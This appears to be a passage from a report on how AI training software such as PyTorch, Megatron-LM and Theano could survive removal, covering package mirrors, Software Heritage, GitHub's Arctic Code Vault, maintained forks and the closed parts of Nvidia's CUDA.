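Docker Hub later restored access, according to the Russian hosting company Reg.ru. Reg.ru had by then set up a proxy for its users, and it recommends keeping the proxy in case of another block. Huecker, another substitute, also began that night, by its own account. The short block left Russian users with more alternatives than before, but a proxy that must fetch new images from Docker still depends on Docker's decisions.

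### Anaconda and permission to redistribute

Anaconda, Inc. assembles and distributes Anaconda, a collection of Python and scientific packages. In the spring of 2019 Chinese universities suspended their mirrors of it. The usual explanation is that the company had not authorised them to redistribute it. Anaconda had been one of Tsinghua's most used mirrors, ranking ninth off campus and sixth on campus in December 2017, according to March 2019 slides by Tsinghua's TUNA (2019). *清华镜像* ("Tsinghua mirror"), a set of personal notes, recorded on 30 May 2019 that the conda installer no longer accepted Tsinghua's address and that the writer had switched back to the default source.

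The mirrors later returned, as the 2024 and 2026 listings at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Westlake show. An owner can resolve a dispute over permission by granting it, but an operator who has received an instruction from above has nobody obvious to ask.

The dispute also depended on a gap in the open licences, which let anyone copy most of the packages in Anaconda but do not stop the company that compiles and hosts them from attaching conditions to its service and its own installer. Anaconda still makes access to its packages subject to its terms of service, and those terms have since led to closures outside China. In October 2024 the German research centre DESY blocked Anaconda's commercial repositories across its network because the company had begun to treat research institutions as commercial users who owed fees. MPSD's *Anaconda Packages* (2024), a notice from a neighbouring institute, said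 that existing installations would keep working and that conda-forge, a free collection maintained by volunteers, would remain available.

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States had to go further. Its computing centre, LCRC, announced that its Anaconda licence would lapse in March 2026 and that it would have to remove every installation. Commercial terms can therefore force the removal of installed copies, at least where the holder is a public institution that intends to obey them. Argonne's users lost little, because the centre offered Miniforge, which uses conda-forge, and considers it an almost direct substitute for most work.

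### Known operators as a point of control

A public mirror has to be easy to find, which makes its operators easy to find too. Shanghai Jiao Tong's help page names the student group responsible and displays a registration number. The group depends on the university for its network and name and earns nothing from the service, so it has little reason to resist an instruction, and it closed its Docker Hub proxy at once. Anyone who wanted to restrict PyTorch in the same way would need to contact a few dozen institutions rather than find individual users.

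The number of places to contact may be falling. In August 2026 more than 27 Chinese universities and research institutes formally launched CERNET Joint Mirrors, which offers their mirrors under one address and forwards each request to a member that can serve it. A failure at one university no longer interrupts users' work, but an instruction to the operator of that address could now affect all of the service's users.

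Mirrors also lose files without anyone ordering their removal. Liu reports that in September 2026 staff at the Huazhong mirror found that two drives had failed in an array that could survive the loss of only one, and that they could recover only the undamaged files. A month earlier, they had stopped guaranteeing copies of operating systems that their makers no longer support, because the mirror was short of space. They also dropped a collection of Android apps larger than 6 TB and redirected users to Tsinghua. Mirrors exist to serve current users, so their staff will reasonably delete files that few people request.

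Closing a mirror does not affect images that people have already downloaded. Docker stores them on the machine's disk, and a server can keep starting programs from them for years. A closure first hurts newcomers and teams whose automated builds start on an empty machine and download every image again. A large AI company typically keeps its own registry, which can supply thousands of machines without contacting Docker Hub.

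Removing PyTorch from both PyPI and Tsinghua's mirror would require the American and Chinese governments to act together, because neither government's orders would bind both the Python Software Foundation and Tsinghua.

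## Software Heritage and the Arctic Code Vault

Archives are meant to keep the files that mirrors drop when few people request them. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that the French public research institute Inria launched in 2016, copies source code continuously and lets anyone read it online. The Arctic Code Vault is a set of film reels that GitHub made in 2020 and placed in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. If PyTorch disappeared from GitHub and PyPI, a copy ought to survive in both archives.

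### How Software Heritage collects and stores code

Programs called listers list every project on a hosting site or package index, such as GitHub, GitLab, Debian or PyPI (Zacchiroli, 2026, *Software Heritage*). Other programs, called loaders, then copy each project, with one loader for each format, such as Git repositories or PyPI's source packages. Di Cosmo (2026), in *Software Heritage*, reports that the archive covers more than 5,000 platforms.

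Software Heritage does not select which code to archive because, it says, people cannot know in advance what will matter. It gives the example of PHP, now a very common language for websites, and says nobody in 1995 could have predicted the success of its first version. Users can also request a particular repository through a form called Save Code Now, and the copying usually takes a few minutes. Software Heritage does not look for compiled programs, but it keeps any that are in a repository.

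Software Heritage computes a hash from the contents of each file, as Git does, and stores the file only if it doesn't already have one with that hash. It then hashes each directory (a list of names and hashes), each commit and each release. It also hashes a snapshot, which records where a repository's branches and releases pointed when the archive's loader visited.

Zacchiroli's example is a tiny project called helloworld. On the first visit, on 9 February 2018, the loader stored three commits with their files, one release and a snapshot. Fifty minutes later nothing had changed, so the snapshot's hash was the same and the archive recorded only the second visit. By the third visit, that afternoon, a new commit had moved the source code into a folder called "src". The archive needed a new commit, new directory lists and a new snapshot, but no second copy of any file that had only moved, because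 moving a file does not change its contents.

Forks take very little extra storage because the archive needs to keep only one copy of each file and commit. A fork of PyTorch, for example, shares almost all of its files and commits with the original.

The hashes also serve as identifiers. A SoftWare Hash Identifier (SWHID) consists of "swh", a version number, a three-letter code for the type of object and the 40-character hash. Identifiers for commits, for example, begin with "swh:1:rev:". The format became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670, in 2025. Anyone can compute a SWHID from their own copy of the code, so unlike a web address, it doesn't depend on a site staying open. Directory identifiers are compatible with Git's, according to Software Heritage's *swh-web API URLs*, and so are commit identifiers. Someone with the commit hash of a PyTorch release could therefore look it up in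 the archive even if GitHub no longer existed.

### Size, funding and mirrors

At the end of 2025 the archive held more than 27 billion distinct files from 421 million projects, about 2 petabytes of data, according to Software Heritage (2026). By March 2026 it had reached 28 billion files. Di Cosmo's slides from the same month give more than 430 million projects and about 3 petabytes. Zacchiroli's figure of 2 petabytes covers only the compressed files, which may explain the difference in size.

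Even the lower figure is about 46 times the size of PyPI. Copying 2 petabytes over a gigabit connection takes at least 185 days, and storing it takes 84 disks of 24 TB each. A determined individual can keep all of PyPI, but a full copy of Software Heritage needs an institution. In its *Ethical Charter for using the archive data*, Software Heritage also asks users not to redistribute the whole archive or large parts of it, which it calls "both unnecessary and dangerous".

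Much of Software Heritage's funding is public. Inria is legally responsible for the archive, and France's 2021 national plan for open science includes support for it. Companies and foundations also contribute. The Sloan Foundation, for example, is funding a two-year project that helps universities find the software their staff have written. A new advisory board, with members from the Eclipse Foundation, Amazon and Anaconda, is to guide Software Heritage towards independence from Inria.

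Stefano Zacchiroli, one of the founders of Software Heritage, told Martinelli in *Beyond backup* that the organization had itself kept three copies of its archive since its early days, but that a software bug "or worse" could destroy all three. It therefore recruits mirrors, which are full copies that other institutions run independently. Zacchiroli says his own team could not destroy or alter one even if it wanted to. ENEA, an Italian state research agency, opened the first in Bologna in December 2023, and GRNET, Greece's public network for research, followed in 2025. According to Software Heritage (2026), a German university was preparing a third in February 2026 and the Spanish institute IMDEA Software had agreed to host another. In Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026), the director says he encourages mirrors to use different storage technology so that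 one fault can't disable all of them.

### Removal requests

Software Heritage does not check what it copies, so its archive contains some illegal or private material. French law shields Inria from liability for copyright infringement as long as it gives rights holders a workable way to request removal. Software Heritage's *Content policy* requires them to identify themselves, give the exact location of the material, cite the relevant law, and show that they contacted the person who published the material or explain why they could not. French law has no equivalent of the American counter-notice, which lets people formally ask a host to restore material of theirs that it has removed.

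An owner who regrets releasing code under an open licence is unlikely to get it removed from Software Heritage. The *Archive content policy* lists, as an example of a malicious request, changing a project's licence to a closed one and then asking the archive to remove the open-source version. Staff check the original licence before they act. If Nvidia moved Megatron-LM to a closed licence, the earlier releases should therefore stay in the archive.

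Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive* describes what happens when staff accept a removal request. They identify every object to remove, pack them into an encrypted bundle from which staff could restore them, and delete the originals from the archive's own storage, search index and download cache. They can also block the project's web address from future copying, but the same code could probably be archived again from a different address.

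Forks make it harder to remove code from Software Heritage. Staff start each removal from one or more addresses. If they find that something newly added to the archive refers to an object they have removed, they must restore the bundle of removed objects and start again, which suggests that they do not delete files other projects still use. Deleting only DeepSpeed's official repository would probably leave most of its code in the archive under its thousands of forks, so an effective order would have to cover the forks too.

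Removing material from the archive in France does not automatically delete it from the mirrors. Software Heritage emails the mirror operators the addresses of the material and a reason for the removal, such as "copyright violation" or "harmful content". Under Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, the operators should hide the material as soon as possible, then decide under their own country's law whether to delete it or make it visible again. Hiding it protects people whose private details were published in a repository, because anyone could otherwise compare the archive with a mirror and find exactly what had been removed. The operators' review protects code from unjustified removal. Software Heritage gives the example of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, which GitHub removed and which Software Heritage says it would have kept.

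### The Arctic Code Vault

On 2 February 2020 GitHub took a snapshot of its public repositories. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, a repository went in if it met any one of these conditions:

- it had a commit between 13 November 2019 and the snapshot;
- it had at least one star (a user's bookmark) and a commit in the year before;
- it had at least 250 stars, however long ago its last commit.

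GitHub excluded private repositories and obscure ones that nobody had worked on recently, and owners could opt out. It copied only the latest version of each project's main branch, so the film holds no earlier versions or commit messages, although GitHub added a list of contributors to each project. It also left out compiled files and other binaries over 100 KB unless the repository had at least 250 stars.

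Piql, a Norwegian storage company, wrote the resulting 21 TB to 186 reels of photographic film that it expects to last a thousand years. The reels reached the mine on 8 July 2020 and are stored 250 metres down in permafrost, in an archive that Piql runs with a Norwegian state-owned mining company.

Anyone recovering PyTorch from the film would start with the index, which is printed in readable text on every reel and gives the location of each repository. Most of the code is stored as QR codes, so they would then photograph the right frames, convert the QR codes back into bytes, decompress them and unpack the file. Each reel has 65,000 frames, according to TechRadar's *A video of GitHub's extraordinary deep freeze archiving project has emerged*, so reading the whole vault would mean scanning about 12 million frames. *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes Of Code*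 (Hale, 2020) quotes the guide's warning, printed on the reels, that decoding the data without computers would be "very tedious and difficult". For readers who may not have computers, GitHub later added the Tech Tree, a collection of mostly human-readable works about computing and the technologies behind it.

A reader would also need to be let into the vault. GitHub's *FAQ* says that the public cannot access the code in the vault, and that GitHub cannot remove anything already stored there. GitHub planned to review the programme every five years and perhaps take another snapshot.

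Smaller film copies are easier to reach. GitHub (2020) gave two reels each to the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford's libraries in California, and kept a fourth set at its headquarters. The sets hold 17,000 repositories, of which about 5,000 were chosen at random and the rest were the most popular and most depended upon.

### Which AI projects the archives hold

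PyTorch, JAX and Megatron-LM were all public and active in 2019, so all three met the rules for the Arctic vault and are almost certainly on the film. PyTorch was popular enough that it is very probably in the library sets too. The copies are old, with PyTorch at about version 1.4 and Megatron-LM from before Megatron Core.

DeepSpeed most likely missed the snapshot by about a week. According to Ecosyste.ms, its repository was created on 23 January 2020, ten days before the snapshot, but it may not have been public then. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* (2020), the post that announced the release, is dated 10 February, and OSDN's *Microsoft Released "DeepSpeed", deep learning optimization technology* gives the same day. Companies often prepare code in private and open it on the day of the announcement, and Microsoft probably did so here. If it had opened DeepSpeed before the snapshot, one commit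 would have been enough to get it onto the film.

Software Heritage very probably holds all four, since it regularly crawls GitHub without selecting among repositories. The age of its copies is less certain. GitHub's FAQ says that its partner archives revisit repositories at intervals of "days, months, or years", and PyTorch changes so fast that a copy a few weeks old may lack hundreds of commits. Software Heritage publishes the date of every visit, and anyone can request a new copy if the latest is too old. A project can also set GitHub to send that request automatically with each release. A few people who expected a ban could therefore update all four copies in an afternoon, at no cost.

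### Restoring PyTorch from Software Heritage

Suppose PyTorch's repository has gone and a programmer wants it back:

1. They search the archive for the old GitHub address, choose a visit and open its snapshot, which lists the branches and releases.
2. They choose a release and download it. The "directory" option gives the files of that one version. The "revision" option gives the equivalent of a Git clone with its history, which can take hours, or days for a huge repository.
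3. They recompute the hashes and compare them with a commit hash from a source they trust.
4. They repeat this for each repository that PyTorch borrows code from, at the commit PyTorch specifies.
5. They publish the result on a new host, so that others can copy it from there.

Step 4 is tedious because PyTorch's files still refer to the old addresses of the borrowed repositories, so the usual command for fetching them fails. The archive probably has most of these repositories. Software Heritage's Git loader now looks for such references whenever it copies a project and checks whether the archive already holds the commits they point to.

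The full history may be harder to recover than the files. Some contributors have changed their names and asked Software Heritage to stop showing the old ones. Replacing a name in the archive's output alters the commit, so the hashes no longer match and downloading the history can fail. PyTorch has so many contributors that at least one such request is quite likely. The code of a single release should be unaffected, since names are stored in commits and not in directories.

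The programmer must now compile the source code. PyTorch's current instructions require a compiler that fully supports C++20, such as gcc 11.3 or newer. Software Heritage also collects source code from the GNU project, which makes gcc, but building a compiler requires a working compiler. An older PyTorch README, from the time of CUDA 10, lists eight further packages to install from Anaconda, including NumPy and Intel's MKL. Most are open source, so the programmer could restore and build those one at a time.

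Nvidia's and Intel's closed libraries can't be restored from either archive, because neither looks for compiled files. The older README gives a setting that builds PyTorch without CUDA. That version runs on ordinary processors, which are fast enough for a person to learn with but far too slow for training a large model. Someone with Nvidia chips would also need a saved copy of Nvidia's software, and even a complete set of software would have to run on whatever machines were in use by then.

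### If a host fails

When the code-hosting sites Gitorious and Google Code shut down, Software Heritage retrieved and kept full copies of their repositories, according to Pellizzari di San Girolamo and Tosoni (2026), in *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph*. Since 2019, Guix, which installs software by building it from source, has automatically used the archive when the original site does not respond. Di Cosmo wants to build a similar fallback for Europe. He estimates that about three-quarters of the world's public software is on GitHub, and argues that all research "would stop" if GitHub or PyPI disappeared.

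For PyTorch that is an exaggeration, because thousands of developers have clones and could publish one within hours, long before the archive had assembled a full history. The archive is more useful for the small repositories that PyTorch borrows from, some of which few people have ever cloned. It would be a poor substitute for GitHub, because assembling a repository from a store that all projects share takes far more work than serving a ready-made copy, and Software Heritage asks people to try everywhere else first.

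The Arctic vault protects against a loss so complete and long-lasting that ordinary disks have also failed. It is no help in an outage, because nobody could get the film out and read it quickly, and in most cases the code would be years out of date.

### If one country orders removal

An American order would bind GitHub but not Inria, so Software Heritage would keep the code unless a French authority ordered its removal. The American order might still reach some copies, because the archive publishes exports of its data on Amazon's storage service and says it also stores data outside Europe with hosting partners. Inria's own copies and the two working mirrors would remain.

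A French order would do more damage at first. Inria is a state institute and would presumably obey, and the mirrors' rules would then require the Italian and Greek operators to hide the code too. They could make it visible again once they decided that the French reason did not apply in their countries. Inria would still have the encrypted bundle, unless the order required it to destroy that as well, and could use it to restore the code if the order were lifted.

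Norway could close the mine archive to GitHub or seize the film reels stored there. That would make little difference to people who want to use the code, since they can't enter the archive now. Norway could not seize the sets held by libraries in Britain, Egypt and the United States.

### If many countries order removal together

Software Heritage's mirrors offer the least protection against joint government action. France, Italy, Greece, Germany and Spain are all in the European Union, so a single EU regulation would apply directly in all five. Most of the operators are public bodies that depend on government money and would find it hard to refuse. A treaty between the EU and the United States could therefore lead to PyTorch's removal from every official copy of the archive. Forks would slow the removal, but the archive's own catalogue would help officials find them. The treaty would not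 bind a mirror in a country that hadn't signed it, and Software Heritage has invited institutions worldwide to host one.

Some of the code would survive in unofficial copies. Di Cosmo says that source code needs to make up about 10 percent of the training data for a good AI model. Many AI companies must therefore hold large collections of public code, which probably include PyTorch. However, these collections are private and belong to the companies that a restraint regime would watch most closely.

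The film itself would probably survive a treaty. GitHub cannot delete single projects from it, and a government that wanted PyTorch gone would have to find and destroy particular reels in Svalbard, Oxford, Alexandria and California. It would have little reason to do so, because it could block access by keeping the mine shut and asking three libraries not to lend their reels. The reels hold a version of PyTorch from February 2020, which lacks the later work that today's large training runs depend on.

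## Theano and Megatron-LM: how forks continue a project

An archive keeps code as it was when it was copied. Somebody has to keep changing the code for it to work with new chips and new versions of Python, and when the original developers won't or can't, others do this in a fork. Theano, an early framework whose creators stopped developing it in 2017, is still in use as a fork of a fork. Nvidia still develops Megatron-LM, but companies and laboratories in several countries maintain their own versions.

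### Forks made to contribute and forks made to continue

Most forks on GitHub have nothing to do with taking over a project. Outsiders can't write to the official repository, so they usually offer a change by forking the repository, making the change in the fork, and asking upstream to accept it. For example, a programmer with the username wplf has a fork of Megatron-LM, and NVIDIA's notes for release 0.18.0, from June 2026, credit wplf with changing one of the library's default settings. Once upstream has accepted a change, the fork has no further purpose, and its owner often forgets it. Many of DeepSpeed's thousands of forks are probably of this kind, so their number is a poor guide to how many people could take over DeepSpeed.

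A fork becomes an independent project when its maintainers publish their own releases and decide what goes into them. They can still bring in upstream's later work by merging it. Git finds the last commit that the two versions have in common and combines what each side has changed since then. If both sides have changed the same lines, Git stops and a person has to choose. Maintainers who have changed little can merge a new upstream release in an afternoon, but those who have reorganised the code may find it easier to copy the few improvements they want by hand, or to stop following upstream.

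### Theano after its university stopped

A machine learning group at the Université de Montréal wrote most of Theano. A Theano user describes a calculation as a formula, which Theano turns into a graph of operations and the numbers that flow between them. Theano then simplifies the graph, works out a second graph for the gradients, and compiles both into fast code. PyTorch, by contrast, records operations as the program runs.

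In September 2017, after almost ten years of work, the group (by then part of a larger institute, MILA) announced that it would stop. It promised one more major version and a year of minimal maintenance, and said that the code would remain available. *Announcing Theano 1.0.0* (Bocco, 2017) announced the release of that version on 16 November. Deep learning researchers already had other frameworks to choose from.

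Statisticians still needed Theano. PyMC is a Python program for Bayesian statistics, which estimates unknown quantities by exploring which values would explain the data well. Since a rewrite in 2016, PyMC had used gradients computed by Theano to guide that exploration. Its developers first tried to move to Google's TensorFlow, but they abandoned the effort after an experimental version, partly because they found TensorFlow "really difficult to work with", as they wrote when they released PyMC 4.0. By February 2021 they had decided to keep Theano and had switched PyMC to their own fork, Theano-PyMC (PyMC, 2021).

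The PyMC group forked Theano even though it already had maintainers' rights to the original repository. In *Drop support for Theano and support Aesara instead*, Benjamin (2021) asked fellow developers of SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, whether to replace their Theano support. Brandon Willard, who led the fork, replied that Theano's original maintainers had asked the PyMC group not to change the old repository. The fork's developers had renamed it Aesara because they had changed so much of Theano's internal structure, though it was still close to a drop-in replacement for ordinary users.

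The name change created work for other projects. SymPy's rules did not let it simply remove a public function, so Willard agreed that it should keep the old Theano code and add a separate module for Aesara. Benjamin pointed out that even support that is being phased out is a burden, because SymPy's automatic tests have to install and run Theano every time.

Aesara's developers dropped parts of Theano that they did not want to maintain. The most important was libgpuarray, which Theano used to run on GPUs. Aesara removed it in version 2.6.0. Willard had already converted a Theano graph into a JAX one, and users who want a GPU now generally run on one through JAX. The fork therefore relied on Google for GPU support, one of the hardest parts of a framework.

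A second split followed on 29 November 2022, when the PyMC team announced that it would fork Aesara as PyTensor, according to HPC2N, a Swedish university computing centre. In the announcement, part of which appears in PyMC's *Fixed broken link in pytensor_announcement.md* (2024), the team explained that it runs by consensus, while a small core group made Aesara's decisions and did not prioritise involving outsiders. It also said that PyMC needed influence over the software it was built on. Aesara did not last long on its own. Its final release capped the compatible version of NumPy, Python's basic array library, and added a notice about the project's status, as Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of aesara* records. Aesara's README now says that nobody actively maintains it, and its owners have made the repository read-only.

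PyTensor's developers published 33 releases between the start of 2026 and version 3.3.8 on 7 November, and it runs on Python 3.12 to 3.14, according to PyMC's *pytensor 3.3.8* (2026). PyMC 6.0, which depends on PyTensor, came out in May. By default, PyMC now compiles its calculations with Numba, a compiler for Python code, instead of generating C code as Theano did, though users can switch back.

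The team behind PyMC and PyTensor is small. NumFOCUS's *PyMC OnePager* (2022), a funding appeal from the non-profit that sponsors PyMC, counted 15 to 20 or more active developers at any time. It asked for $10,000 to $40,000 a year to protect the time of the most productive ones. These figures cover all of PyMC, so PyTensor's share must be smaller.

The developers kept Theano going partly because its graph suits Bayesian statistics unusually well, as Grabowski and Vieira explain in *Recent Developments in Pytensor, the Successor Package to Theano*. PyMC can take a graph that generates random data and rewrite it into one that computes how probable the observed data are. Grabowski and Vieira also list uses in deep learning, such as finding the operations that make up a language model's attention step and replacing them with a faster version. But PyTensor mainly serves as PyMC's engine, and the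 deep learning researchers for whom Montreal had written Theano had moved to other software. A fork's maintainers keep up the parts they use themselves, so someone who stored Theano in 2017 hoping to train neural networks on GPUs would have found little help in its successors.

### The descendants of Megatron-LM

Megatron-LM's forks exist for a different reason. Nvidia still develops the project, but the forks' owners mostly want the code to do something Nvidia has no interest in, such as running well on a rival's chips.

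One family of forks began at Microsoft, whose Megatron-DeepSpeed builds DeepSpeed into Nvidia's code. BigScience, the international research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, describes its own *Megatron-DeepSpeed* (2021) as a "detached" fork of Microsoft's. It replaced Nvidia's pipeline parallelism with DeepSpeed's, used DeepSpeed's ZeRO method to save memory, and changed the models to suit the project. BigScience made no general promise to follow Nvidia's code, and the fork last changed in March 2024. Stopping was reasonable, since the fork was made to train particular models. Microsoft's version may have lasted longer. Enterprise DNA's *Megatron-DeepSpeed*, an automatically compiled listing that probably refers to Microsoft's fork, gives 14 August 2025 as the last update.

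Argonne National Laboratory keeps another fork of Megatron-LM. An older guide from its supercomputing centre, ALCF, describes a fork of Microsoft's version with some helper scripts for starting runs. *Megatron-DeepSpeed*, ALCF's guide for the Aurora supercomputer, which has Intel GPUs, describes a library that works on "any GPU" and automatically picks the right device and communication software.

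Baidu, the Chinese internet company, follows Nvidia much more closely. Baidu Baige's *Loong-Megatron* adds support for Baidu's own XPU chips, along with bug fixes and ways to save chip memory, for instance by moving individual tables of numbers off the chip while it doesn't need them. It even borrows a piece of DeepSpeed to speed up the step that updates the weights. Its rules for staying close to Nvidia are sensible:

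- Baidu opens a separate branch for each Nvidia release that it adopts.
- When Nvidia adds a feature that Baidu had written itself, Baidu normally drops its own version and uses Nvidia's.
- Its engineers put changes in the software above Megatron where they can, so that there is less to merge.
- They consider sending important fixes back to Nvidia.

The branch that the README describes starts from Nvidia's release 0.15.0. Nvidia has since reached 0.20.1, though Baidu may have opened newer branches.

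Huawei avoids most merging by not copying Megatron-LM. Ascend's *MindSpeed* is an add-on for Huawei's Ascend chips. The user installs Huawei's driver, firmware and other chip software, then MindSpeed, then downloads Nvidia's Megatron-LM and selects a matching release. One installation guide pairs MindSpeed 1.0.0 with Megatron's 0.6.0. MindSpeed comes from Gitee, a Chinese host, but the guide has the user download Megatron-LM from GitHub, so if Nvidia removed the repository, this step would fail until somebody changed the address to another copy. Ascend's *MindSpeed LLM* builds on MindSpeed with tools for language models, from preparing data to evaluating the result.

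Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, takes a similar approach with *MT-MegatronLM*. The company names a single Megatron-LM commit as the stable one because it cannot support every version of a project that changes so fast. It invites outside developers to try newer versions themselves.

AMD also has its own version. AMD's *Stanford Megatron-LM on ROCm documentation* (2026) lists support for four kinds of model, BERT, GPT, T5 and ICT, all of which existed by 2019. This suggests that AMD's version has not kept up with much of Nvidia's recent work.

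If Nvidia closed Megatron-LM, all these groups would still have a working copy for their own chips, but they would lose the new releases that save them most of the development work. Baidu is probably the best prepared to continue alone, since its engineers already modify the code extensively and compare it with each Nvidia release. Huawei and Moore Threads could continue from the Nvidia version they now use, but they would have to maintain code that they have so far been able to leave alone. None of these groups has had a reason to keep the code running on Nvidia's future chips without Nvidia, and for American companies that work would be the hardest to replace.

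### How unchanged software stops working

When an add-on needs one particular Megatron release, that is an early stage of software decay. The later stages are easier to see in Theano. Baskerville's *Theano 1.1.2-fosscuda-2020b-PyMC* lists what that British supercomputer needs to run Theano-PyMC on GPUs: Python 3.8.6 built with the GCC 10.2.0 compiler, Nvidia's CUDA 11.1.1 and cuDNN 8.0.4, and libgpuarray 0.7.6. A laboratory might want to move this set to a new machine with current Nvidia GPUs.

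The new chips need a recent driver and a version of CUDA that supports their design. CUDA 11.1 dates from 2020, so its compiler can't produce code specifically for chips that Nvidia designed later. The laboratory therefore installs newer versions of CUDA and cuDNN. This creates a problem with libgpuarray, which was written for the old versions and has nobody left to adapt it. Aesara has dropped it, and Debian deleted it from its development collection on 14 January 2024, according to Debian's *News for package libgpuarray*.

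A determined programmer might patch libgpuarray, but the new machine's operating system comes with a newer Python, which needs a newer NumPy. Theano writes C code that calls NumPy's internals directly, and NumPy 2.0 changed some of those internals. According to a copy of the PyMC team's release notes, PyTensor lost the C version of one operation in the release that added support for NumPy 2.0 and Python 3.13. The developers of exoplanet, a set of tools for astronomers, had earlier forked Theano-PyMC only to make it work with recent versions of NumPy.

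Theano also compiles its C code on the user's machine, so it needs a suitable compiler whenever it runs. A compiler that is too new can reject old code, and each CUDA release supports only certain compilers. The repairs are not very hard individually, but each can expose another fault, and together they require someone who understands Python, C, NumPy and Nvidia's libraries.

The chain is much shorter without the GPU. The University of Birmingham still offers Theano-PyMC built with tools from 2021, and BEAR's *Theano 1.1.2-foss-2021b-PyMC* lists it for three families of Intel processors. The newest, Emerald Rapids, came out two years after those tools. Newer Intel processors still run old programs, so freezing the software that runs on them works well. Nvidia's GPUs change more between generations, and large training runs need GPUs or similar chips.

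The software for training large models has the same weakness. BigScience instructs users of its Megatron fork to compile the libraries apex and DeepSpeed from source and to set an option naming their Nvidia chip's architecture. The training script compiles more GPU code the first time it runs, so the installed CUDA version should match the one used to build PyTorch. Anyone reviving the fork in 2026 would have to choose between old versions of everything, which may not support the available chips, and new versions that BigScience never tested with its code. Nvidia itself, in an older Megatron README that Baidu reproduces, recommends the previous month's container image over the latest one.

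The original code for AlexNet has been saved but is hard to run. AlexNet is the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led many researchers to take up deep learning. The Computer History Museum in California published the code in 2025. Researchers at the University of Toronto had trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, and Nvidia's current tools no longer produce code for cards of that generation. Running the original would probably require an old card and old software, or rewriting the parts that use the GPU. Few people would bother, because the design is public and a programmer can write the same network in PyTorch in a few dozen lines.

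Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, studied how long development continued on 28 open-source tools for testing whether models cope with hostile or unusual inputs. They counted a tool as inactive if its main branch had received no commit for 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive and one had been archived by its owner. The median time to inactivity, excluding the archived tool, was 3.39 years. They estimated that 92 percent of tools were still active after one year but only 30 percent after five.

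The researchers point out that an inactive tool isn't necessarily broken, and they did not try to run the tools. A finished tool may work for years with no commits, but these depend on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which keep changing, so a long period without commits makes problems more likely. CleverHans was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars on GitHub. The sample is small and mostly academic, and PyTorch has far more people with a commercial reason to maintain it. The smaller libraries that a training run depends on may be more like these 28.

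### What a fork needs if upstream vanishes

A fork first needs maintainers, and how many depends on how much of the old project they want to keep. PyMC's 15 to 20 developers could maintain Theano because they dropped its GPU library and did not have to support new chips themselves. A PyTorch fork meant only to keep existing features working would need far fewer people than the hundreds behind an official release, perhaps a few dozen experienced ones. But it would need specialists in several layers of the software, and many of them work for Meta, Nvidia, AMD and similar companies.

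A training library also needs machines for testing, because a fault in the way thousands of chips exchange data may not appear on eight of them. Much of the development and automatic testing of Megatron Core happened inside NVIDIA until December 2025, when the company moved this work to GitHub, where outsiders can watch it. Developers of forks can now see more of how NVIDIA tests its library, but they would still have to supply the hardware, and maintainers without money tend to neglect testing. According to BigScience's README, developers had to start the project's tests by hand.

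A fork also needs somebody to receive reports of security flaws, fix the flaws and publish new packages, and a way for users to tell its packages from an impostor's. This matters a great deal to a company whose training machines are connected to the internet, but much less to someone who trains models on an isolated cluster and could run a frozen copy for years without any fixes.

Chip makers and cloud companies are the most likely suppliers of all this, because they own test machines and can't sell their chips without software. They already do some of the work. The README in the PyTorch Foundation's DeepSpeed repository names the Nvidia and AMD chips on which the developers test it. It lists other hardware, including Huawei's, separately and records whether the contributing company or the DeepSpeed project has checked that it works. National laboratories such as Argonne could help too, unless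 their governments forbade it. A restraint regime that covered the main chip-making countries would therefore remove most of the likely maintainers. If the regime left out China, Huawei, Baidu and Moore Threads could continue the work and would have strong reasons to do so.

Foundation ownership can make it easier to continue a project after its original developer leaves. When Montreal's group lost interest in Theano, it still controlled the repository and the name, so the developers who continued the work had to start a new repository under another name and persuade projects like SymPy to follow. PyTorch and DeepSpeed now belong to foundations under the Linux Foundation, so Meta or Microsoft could withdraw its staff but could not close the project or take back the name. The remaining contributors could carry on at the same address, and users would not have to change anything. Nvidia still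 owns Megatron-LM, so that project does not have this protection.

A foundation does not employ most of the programmers, though. If several large companies withdrew their staff at once, PyTorch would keep its name and website but slowly lose the people who understand it. A foundation also offers little protection from a government. The Linux Foundation is an American organisation, and an order from the US government could bind it just as it could bind Meta. If that happened, the name and the official servers would be lost together, and the work would fall to forks in other countries that already have their own copy of the code, their own chips and engineers who know the code.

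## CUDA: the part of the software that Nvidia controls

A fork of PyTorch or Megatron-LM that trains models on Nvidia chips still needs CUDA, the software through which programs use those chips. Nvidia keeps most of CUDA's source code private, so nobody could take it over as PyMC's developers took over Theano, whose source code they had. This makes CUDA the part of the software layer that a single company is most likely to be able to withdraw.

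### From a line of code to the chip

To use a GPU directly, a programmer writes a kernel, a small function that the chip runs in thousands of copies at once, each on a different piece of the data. Nvidia's compiler translates the kernel into PTX, an intermediate code that works for many chip designs, and usually also into machine code for particular chips. When the program runs, it calls the CUDA runtime, a library that reserves memory on the chip and launches kernels through the driver. If the program has no machine code for the computer's chip, the driver compiles the PTX while the program runs. A program can therefore run on a chip that Nvidia designed years later, if the driver supports that chip.

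The driver consists of user-space libraries, which run alongside the user's program, and kernel modules, which run inside the core of the operating system and control access to the hardware. (Functions that run on the GPU are also called kernels, but the two uses are unrelated.) Recent GPUs also have a small processor that starts and manages the chip. Nvidia ships this processor's firmware as files with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*.

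| Part | Job | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL | Exchanges data between chips | Open |
| cuDNN, cuBLAS and other mathematical libraries | Run common calculations quickly | Closed |
| Compiler | Translates CUDA code for the chip | Mostly closed |
| Runtime | Reserves memory and launches kernels | Closed |
| Driver: user-space libraries | Compile PTX and send work to the chip | Closed |
| Driver: kernel modules | Control access to the hardware | Open |
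| Firmware | Starts and manages the chip | Closed |

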